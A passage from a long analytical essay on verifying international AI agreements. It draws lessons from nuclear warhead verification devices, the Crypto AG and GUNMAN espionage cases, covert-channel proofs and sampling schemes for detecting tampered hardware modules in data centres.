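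The Americans built two prototypes, and both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. No diagnostic information was available in that mode, so engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested adding a display of error codes that only the host could see, connected by a one-way link to assure the inspector that the host was not using the display to tamper with the device.

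The Americans showed the first prototype at a workshop in June 1999 and the second to Russian visitors the following summer. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes the second event, where the Russians chose a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement. They then saw the watchdog shut the system down and were allowed to examine the equipment.

*Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) noted that the three parties had made no legal commitment to use any of this. The initiative ended after the political mood in both countries changed. Engineers continued working on the AVNG and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but it was never used under a treaty.

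### TRIS

The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia National Laboratories developed from 1999 to 2001, compares an object with a template. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes its two computers, which are separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer handles the secret readings. The "black" computer operates the keypad and a four-line display, which is all the inspector sees. The computers communicate by light through pinholes in the plate.

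While secret data are present, the red computer can send only whole numbers, each standing for a message already stored in the black computer. Longer items, such as cryptographic keys, can pass between the two computers only before the red one has read anything secret.

The host supplies TRIS because Seager and colleagues consider protecting the secret more important than convincing the inspector. Under two earlier arms treaties, INF and START, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. With TRIS, inspectors needed ways to check a machine that belonged to the host.

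To check the case, the inspector runs a scanner over it for about ten minutes. The metal in each weld crystallises in a random pattern, so the scan can identify the case and reveal any holes. To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the device combines it with its programs to calculate a hash. The hash should match the one from an identical device known to have the right programs. A rigged device could keep a clean copy of the programs to pass this test, so the inspector also has to be sure about the hardware.

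A digital signature protects the template. TRIS makes the signing key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side alone can work out the key and forge a template. The signature scheme is DSA, in which Simmons had found a lot of room for hidden messages. But the signature stays with the template on the red side, so the inspector does not receive it.

The first version had weak points. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the instrument that sorted the gamma rays by energy was outside the protected case, and one logic chip contained data that the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, which puts the red and black sides in separate cases and turns the circuit boards to make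 them easier to X-ray.

### Torland and Luvania

Britain and Norway tried to build a shared measuring device for warhead inspections. Their project, which began in 2007, was the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a design, and each built a prototype. Hoibraten (2011) describes a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that showed a green light if the detector found the right material and a red light if it did not.

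Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, with Norway as the nuclear power and Britain as the inspector, according to the UK government (2010). They swapped roles in 2010. Because Norway has no warheads, they used a cobalt-60 source in place of fissile material. They also published the software and circuit diagrams for a second device, which measured the ratio of two types of plutonium.

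Joint design removes the suspicion that one side planned a backdoor from the start, but each side still has to watch the finished device. Trust between the people involved can also break down. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that confidence between the players was easily disrupted in an American–British dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011.

### A processor with 4,237 transistors

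Kütt and Glaser observe that most of these projects promised simplicity but used fairly complicated electronics. One of the Trilateral prototypes had five computers, and a later American design ran Windows XP. Their own first attempt at Princeton in 2015, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), was a platform for trying out ideas and used a modern circuit board with a proprietary processor design.

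They built its successor, IBX II, around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while modern chips have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 in detail and built a copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that the chip's makers are very unlikely to have included a backdoor against a warhead detector designed decades later.

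IBX II sorts about 262,000 gamma rays by energy into 12 groups. For each group, it compares the number of gamma rays, *M*, with the number in the template, *T*, by calculating (*M* − *T*)²/*T*, and then adds up the results. If the template has 400 gamma rays in a group and the object produces 440, that group adds 4 to the total. The object passes if the total is below a limit the two sides have negotiated.

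In the tests, the reference object was a cobalt-60 source, and the "fake" was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. Each object was measured 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the totals for the two were clearly separate. The prototype showed its results on a monitor, but Kütt and Glaser expect a field version to use a few lights. The prototype's program was only about 4,000 bytes long, so both sides could read every instruction. Kütt and Glaser still planned to work out how to confirm that a given chip is an unmodified 6502, perhaps with high-resolution X-rays.

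No device of this kind has checked warheads under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics, but politics also played a part. Sandia developed TRIS's forerunner for START III, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007), but the United States and Russia never concluded that treaty. The lack of use therefore doesn't prove that rivals would have rejected every device, but no device has been tested by a host with real secrets at stake and an inspector whose government depended on the result.

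### Measuring without recording the secret

All these devices read the secret first and then hide it, so the host has to trust the part that hides it. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a measurement that never records the secret. Princeton University (2016) calls it a zero-knowledge protocol, after the cryptographic proofs of the same name.

In this method, neutrons pass through the warhead into a set of detectors, where they form bubbles. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 bubbles to one detector and 700 to another. Many such counts would reveal the warhead's shape. Before the test, the host secretly preloads the first detector with 700 bubbles and the second with 300. After the test, the inspector counts 1,000 in each and learns only that the warhead matched. If the host presents a dummy that adds 500 bubbles to the first detector, the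 inspector counts 1,200 there instead of 1,000.

The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the two sides also measure a trusted reference warhead. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes with which object. If the host has made one set to suit the dummy, the coin toss exposes the cheating half the time. After ten rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of not being caught is one in 1,024.

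Even random variation could leak information. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles and the warhead added about 300, repeated totals would typically vary by about 17, the square root of 300. In the other detector, where the warhead added about 700, they would vary by about 26. The host therefore has to preload the bubbles by the same kind of random process, so that totals in both detectors vary by about 32 whatever the warhead's shape.

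Researchers at Princeton tested the idea in 2016. Seed Daily reported that Sébastien Philippe, who led the work, called it the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. Princeton University listed several open questions, including how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead and how to irradiate real warheads safely.

Physicists at MIT have proposed a related method that scrambles the measurement physically, so that two identical warheads produce the same unintelligible result. One of the physicists, Areg Danagoulian, said in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* that physics can't be hacked the way electronics can.

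The Princeton method can still leak the secret, because people have to handle the equipment. Anyone who counts the preloaded bubbles before the test can subtract them from 1,000 and get the secret. The host has to guard the detectors until the measurement, while the inspector needs to be sure that the host doesn't replace them after the coin toss. An honest host can also leak information by placing the warhead slightly wrong, because the inspector would then see where the totals differ from 1,000. But the method doesn't store the secret on a computer, so there is none that a spy could have tampered with in advance.

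### From a warhead to a data centre

An AI module has to pass the same two tests, and each side will again suspect whoever handled it last. Sastre's reasoning also still applies, because a host can't recall copied weights, while an inspector can usually accept learning of a violation a few days late. But his order of custody suits a short visit. An inspector can take a warhead detector home after one measurement, but a module would have handled months or years of the host's secrets before the inspector took it away.

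A warhead detector runs one fixed check on each warhead, which takes minutes or hours, and is then turned off. The rules that Baker and colleagues consider would cover thousands of AI chips working for months, so a module would have to run continuously and send yes-or-no results about work that keeps changing. It would therefore have more opportunities to leak secrets and more faults for the two sides to argue about.

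The module also has to handle too much data to be built entirely from vintage parts. IBX II can register at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second and reads one byte for each. A network tap on a 100-gigabit cable has to handle 12.5 billion bytes a second, more than 600,000 times as many.

In thirty years, no warhead detector satisfied both sides, even with a fixed task. Petrie and colleagues suggest updating the guarantee processor's software every three months, which would make agreement harder still because both sides would have to be satisfied with each update.

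The physical zero-knowledge method doesn't transfer directly to data centres either, because it needs two objects that should be identical. Warheads of the same type nearly are, but a data centre does different work every day. The nearest equivalent is a tap that receives only encrypted traffic, so it never holds readable data.

The American design that ran Windows XP did its measuring on a complicated computer, but its barrier was a simple 8-bit chip with custom software. An AI module with a programmable test and an output limit fixed in hardware would follow the same plan. The host could examine the simple chip thoroughly, but the inspector would gain much less. If the host had rigged the processor behind it, the chip would work correctly and still relay a false "pass" every day.

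## Whether rivals can confirm that no covert channel exists

To be sure that a module leaks nothing, the host has to establish three things: the design contains no covert channel, the module that arrives at the data centre matches the design, and nobody changes the module while it is there. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. For example, a flawless design doesn't protect the host if someone added a chip to the module in the factory, and confirming that the module matches its design doesn't help if the designer built in a covert channel.

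### What a proof about the design covers

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a property of designs without covert channels. They treated a computer as a machine that changes state each time a user gives it an input. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can change what the second group sees. The test compares two runs from the same starting state, one with a full sequence of inputs and one with the first group's inputs deleted. If the second group sees the same outputs in both runs for every possible sequence, the first group can't send it a message through the machine.

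For a verification module, the strict definition would forbid even an honest verdict, because the verdict depends on the host's secret data. The two sides need a looser version that lets the verdict through and nothing else. Let *R*(*s*) be the correct report for secret data *s*, and *O*(*s*) everything the inspector can observe. The requirement is then:

if *R*(*s*₁) = *R*(*s*₂), then *O*(*s*₁) = *O*(*s*₂).

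If two data centres comply with the treaty, their modules must look exactly the same to the inspector, even if one is training a new model and the other is only answering customers' queries.

Engineers can try to show that the module has no covert channel with a formal proof, which covers every possible input rather than only those somebody tested. A hostile designer could make the module leak only after it reads a particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a million numbers a second would need about 290,000 years on average to find that number. A proof would fail at the line of the program that checks for it.

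In 2013 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof of this kind for seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code. The proof did not cover timing, and it assumed that the processor worked as its manual described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that let one program work out another's secrets by measuring how long it takes to fetch data from memory. The processors still returned the right result for every calculation, so a proof about results could not have exposed the flaws.

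Engineers can add timing to the proof, but only by describing the inside of the processor in much more detail. The physical module also has voltages, heat and radio waves that vary continuously and depend slightly on the data. If *O* included the module's exact power use, hardly any real device would meet the requirement, so the host has to deal with these leaks through fixed sending times, filters and shielding.

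Proofs also become harder as programs grow. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. It recommends repeatedly finding ways to break the system and repairing the flaws. That suits a company that can patch its software after a break-in, but if a host discovers a flaw because its key was stolen, repairing the flaw won't make the key secret again.

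### Cipher machines with a built-in weakness

Customers of the Swiss company Crypto AG relied on encryption machines whose design they could not judge. The company sold these machines to more than 120 countries for encrypting government messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company, as The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 from a classified CIA history. The new owners sold many customers machines with encryption that looked sound but that American and German codebreakers could break.

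A customer who took such a machine apart and compared it with its plans would have found that they matched, because the weakness was in the plans. The owners wanted encryption that would pass the usual statistical tests, with flaws that would look like mistakes if anyone noticed them. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War in 1982, but an expert from the company persuaded it to keep using the machines. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they suspected the company had ties to the West.

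A host therefore needs its own specialists who can find a flaw in the module's design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues also suggest developing parts of the verification system in public and paying large prizes to anyone who finds a serious flaw. They think this could test the system more thoroughly than even the great powers could alone. The prizes would attract independent researchers, but an intelligence service that found a flaw might prefer to exploit it rather than report it for the money.

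### From the agreed list to the finished board

Brotz proposes checking a device at every step of its development. The two sides first agree on a list of functions, and any function not on it is forbidden. They then check the circuit diagram against the list, the table of electrical connections against the diagram, the board layout against the table, and the finished board against the layout.

Once both sides have approved a compiled program, they can check the installed copy exactly by comparing the two bit by bit. But a board layout looks nothing like the table of connections it came from, so engineers have to judge whether the two do the same job and whether the layout does anything extra. Brotz expects some doubt to remain even when the engineers find a match. He adds that in many cases the tools for making such judgements are still a research topic or don't exist.

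If the engineers overlook an extra connection in the layout, the next check won't reveal it, because the finished board will match the layout. To catch the mistake, they would have to compare the board directly with the original list, which Brotz considers harder and less certain.

He suggests measuring each method by planting changes in a design and counting how many it finds. One organisation would build the equipment and another would test it blind. The result would show how well the method detects changes that the testers thought of, but a hostile state would look for ones they hadn't.

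Even the engineers' tools can add something that appears in none of the documents. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a rigged compiler, the program that translates readable code into machine code. The compiler added a secret password to the login program whenever it translated that program. It also added the rigging to new versions of itself, so the readable code of both programs looked clean.

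### Dismantling a random sample

To check that the delivered modules match the design, the host can order more than it needs and take some apart. Suppose the inspector's agents have altered a share *p* of a large delivery, and the host dismantles *n* modules picked at random. If dismantling always reveals the change, the chance of finding at least one altered module is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a tenth of the modules altered and ten dismantled, this gives a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance is higher in a small delivery, because each unaltered module the host dismantles makes the next more likely to be altered. If 20 modules arrive, two of them altered, and the host dismantles ten, the chance that it dismantles neither altered module is 10/20 × 9/19, or 24 per cent, so it has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one. If dismantling reveals the change only half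 the time, that chance falls to 44 per cent.

If the agents have altered all 20 modules, every module the host opens contains the change, and detection depends on whether the laboratory can recognise it. Opening more modules adds little, because if the laboratory's instruments can't show the change in the first module, they will probably miss it in the tenth. The laboratory also has no unaltered module for comparison. Researchers have demonstrated alterations too small for normal inspection to find, and hardware can be manipulated even below the level of a single transistor, according to Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*.

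Harack and colleagues know of no way to image an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, without destroying it. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state could inspect dozens of chips, find no tampering, and still have no guarantee about the rest. They think random inspection constrains a cheater who has to modify a lot of hardware, but can't protect against an attack that needs only one modified device.

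A spy may need to alter only one module to steal an encryption key. If each of a hundred thousand AI chips has its own module, dismantling 1,000 modules at random gives the host a 1 per cent chance of finding the altered one. The host is therefore better off with a design that needs few modules. If it needed only one network tap, it could order 20, dismantle 19 at random and install the last. A spy who altered one tap would have a 5 per cent chance of having it installed, and if he altered more, at least one would reach the laboratory, which would still have to recognise the change.

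### Sixteen typewriters

In 1984, after a warning from an ally that had found a bug in its own equipment, the US National Security Agency (NSA) replaced about 11 tons of electronic equipment at the American embassy in Moscow. It shipped the old equipment home in an operation called GUNMAN. According to the agency's published history, technicians X-rayed the machines and noticed unusual coils in the power switch of an IBM electric typewriter.

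They eventually found bugs in 16 typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. The electronics were inside a metal support bar that looked solid. Magnetic sensors in the bar picked up the movements of the parts that select each letter, and a transmitter sent the results in short radio bursts. The Soviets had been reading American typing since 1976.

Ordinary inspections of the American embassy missed the Soviet bugs in its IBM typewriters for eight years, although a typewriter is far simpler than a modern processor. The Soviets could switch the bugs off when they expected a search, but X-rays eventually revealed them. IBM wasn't hostile, and its design had no covert channel. The Soviets had probably altered the typewriters while they were in customs.

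The search succeeded because the NSA had the machines in its own laboratory, where the Soviets couldn't interfere, and had good reason to believe there was something to find. A host could also take randomly chosen modules to its own laboratory, but its belief that there was something to find would be harder to sustain if sample after sample turned out to be clean.

### Keeping the module unchanged

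After installation, the host worries about what the inspector could do to the module unobserved during repair visits, and the inspector worries about what the host could do during its own examinations. For warhead equipment, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls such examinations "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host" because the inspector may not be present.

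Harack and colleagues suggest watching the equipment with cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which could detect someone touching it without revealing what the chips are calculating. They also describe "liveness pings", cryptographic questions that the inspector sends every few seconds and that can be answered only with the module's original secret key. A missing answer suggests that someone may be tampering with the module, but a thief who has copied the key can answer too.

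Pings would also create a new path for leaks. A ping every five seconds would produce 17,280 answers a day. If a rigged module could hide one bit in each, it could leak 67 keys of 256 bits daily. To prevent this, the host would have to require that each answer have only one valid form and be sent at a fixed time. Alternatively, the device that sends the pings could stay inside the building and send out only an alarm.

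Cankaya thinks seals and similar devices are unlikely to stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever. He therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will monitor the equipment for as long as it is in use.

The host's specialists would also have to check every software update for covert channels. Petrie and colleagues suggest updating the module every three months, which would mean about 20 updates in five years. Confirming that the module runs the approved version is easier because that comparison can be exact, provided that the module can't show inspectors the approved copy while running another.

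### Where "no accepted method" comes from

Cankaya supports his distrust of chips by quoting "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He links the quotation to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). That paper is MIT's proposal for physically scrambling warhead measurements, not a review, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics.

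Other specialists share their view. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that information barriers shift the problem to electronics, which somebody then has to check for spyware and backdoors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) maintains that complete physical inspection is still impossible for digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, and that a purely analogue system would be much easier to authenticate. Both papers promote alternatives to digital electronics, but Brotz, whose laboratory has built electronic warhead detectors for decades, also concedes that some doubt remains.

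The quotation is about proof, and taken literally it would apply to almost any complicated physical object. Engineers can prove that a design lacks a particular flaw, and they can calculate how likely a sample is to include an altered module. But they have no method for ruling out flaws nobody has thought of, let alone one that a rival government accepts. Certainty is therefore impossible, though a simple enough processor might still satisfy both sides. Brotz and Hymel call it conventional wisdom that more complex equipment is harder to authenticate (*Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, 2016).

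### An open processor for both sides

Petrie and Aarne believe rivals could trust a guarantee processor if its design were open to everyone. Their goals include avoiding backdoors for surveillance or control, avoiding deliberate security flaws, and letting third parties confirm that the system works as expected. The AI chip could remain secret, because the processor checks the chip's inputs and outputs without relying on the chip's internal workings.

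Publishing the design would help both sides look for covert channels in it, but wouldn't show that a delivered processor matches the design. Petrie and Aarne say that building the processor into the AI chip would give the best security but make outside audits harder. They would like to see systems deployed by 2027, but estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding a separate processor to existing chips would be faster, but might require extra security in the supply chain.

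A processor fast enough to check the traffic between neighbouring AI chips as it passes will probably need advanced manufacturing, and nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip after it is made.

Harack and colleagues say that reliable imaging is possible for chips with a single layer and much larger features than advanced chips have. For advanced chips, both sides would have to take part in design and production. Rival states' engineers could work together, as American and Soviet teams did on nuclear verification. But the leading chip companies would risk exposing their trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from these companies and their governments.

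They are still fairly optimistic, and think existing technology lets rivals verify each other's hardware and software, though engineers would first have to rebuild much of it in a form that both can inspect. They rely partly on remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to certify which program it is running. The certificate can be trusted only if the chip can, so the two sides would still have to confirm that the chip matches its design.

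American and Russian weapons laboratories have worked on this before. A 2007 paper by Tolk and colleagues at VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that the Russians evaluated Sandia's trusted processor for warhead detectors and then used the experience to develop their own. The laboratories evidently thought a trustworthy processor was possible, but they ended up with a separate one for each country instead of one that both trusted.

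### Confining a module that the host distrusts

Cankaya would treat every foreign chip as hostile and confine it with splitters, one-way links and walls. He would largely give up the search for a general-purpose processor that two rivals can trust.

He has doubts about even the smallest parts. A network tap needs a sophisticated signal-processing chip to turn light into ones and zeros. Securing the supply chain for such chips takes years and expensive facilities, even if only one government's security agencies have to trust the result.

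If a trusted processor has a backdoor that both sides missed, it can leak without raising an alarm, so the host has to establish that there is no backdoor. Confinement removes that requirement for leaks through the monitored fibre. If a confined tap sends a stolen key that way, the host will see that the bits differ from its own calculation and can stop them, even if the tap is full of backdoors.

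Each side still needs some processors that it can trust without relying on the other. Cankaya's rules require each side to make and assemble these in its own country. The United States and China can make simple chips, but many smaller states can't. A state that buys its trusted equipment abroad is in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers, who wrongly believed that their machines protected them.

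The two positions overlap in practice. Harack and colleagues suggest that if there is no single device both sides can trust, two or more independently designed devices could record the same traffic, and only the host's device would keep a readable copy. Cankaya wants the most important processors in his design to be small enough for engineers to prove their logic correct, even though only one side has to trust each of them.

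### Splitters, walls and people

Confinement moves the problem from the chip to the splitters, the enclosures and the people who inspect them, but some of these are much easier to check. A laboratory would probably recognise any alteration to a glass splitter. In the example with 20 modules, that would bring the host close to 76 per cent, and the host could raise the figure by dismantling more. The Moscow typewriters suggest that the laboratory should examine the housing and supports as carefully as the glass.

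Confirming that no signal passes through the walls is more difficult. Harack and colleagues point out that to show a data centre has no unmonitored connection, its owner has to show that none of the equipment inside can transmit a signal out of the building. Smaller electronics make this harder, and even small drones could carry hidden devices in. Still, the host can test a wall with a transmitter and calculate an upper limit on the leak, but it has no similar way to measure how many backdoors remain in a processor.

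Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This may help against individuals being bribed, but the host should assume that everyone the inspector sends could be working for the same intelligence service. So the host has to rely on its own guards, as it already does against other spies.

Even a trusted processor would need guards and an enclosure. If it had a backdoor, the enclosure might be the host's only remaining protection, so the host has good reason to confine a module that has passed every inspection.

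Confinement can't protect the host from sabotage. A rigged guarantee processor with the power to disable the AI chip could do so on a date chosen before installation, without sending or receiving any data. If a treaty requires only evidence, the host can give the module no power over its hardware and treat it as hostile. If the module also has to enforce the treaty's limits, the host has to trust the processor, and nobody has yet shown how rivals could confirm that an advanced processor matches its design.
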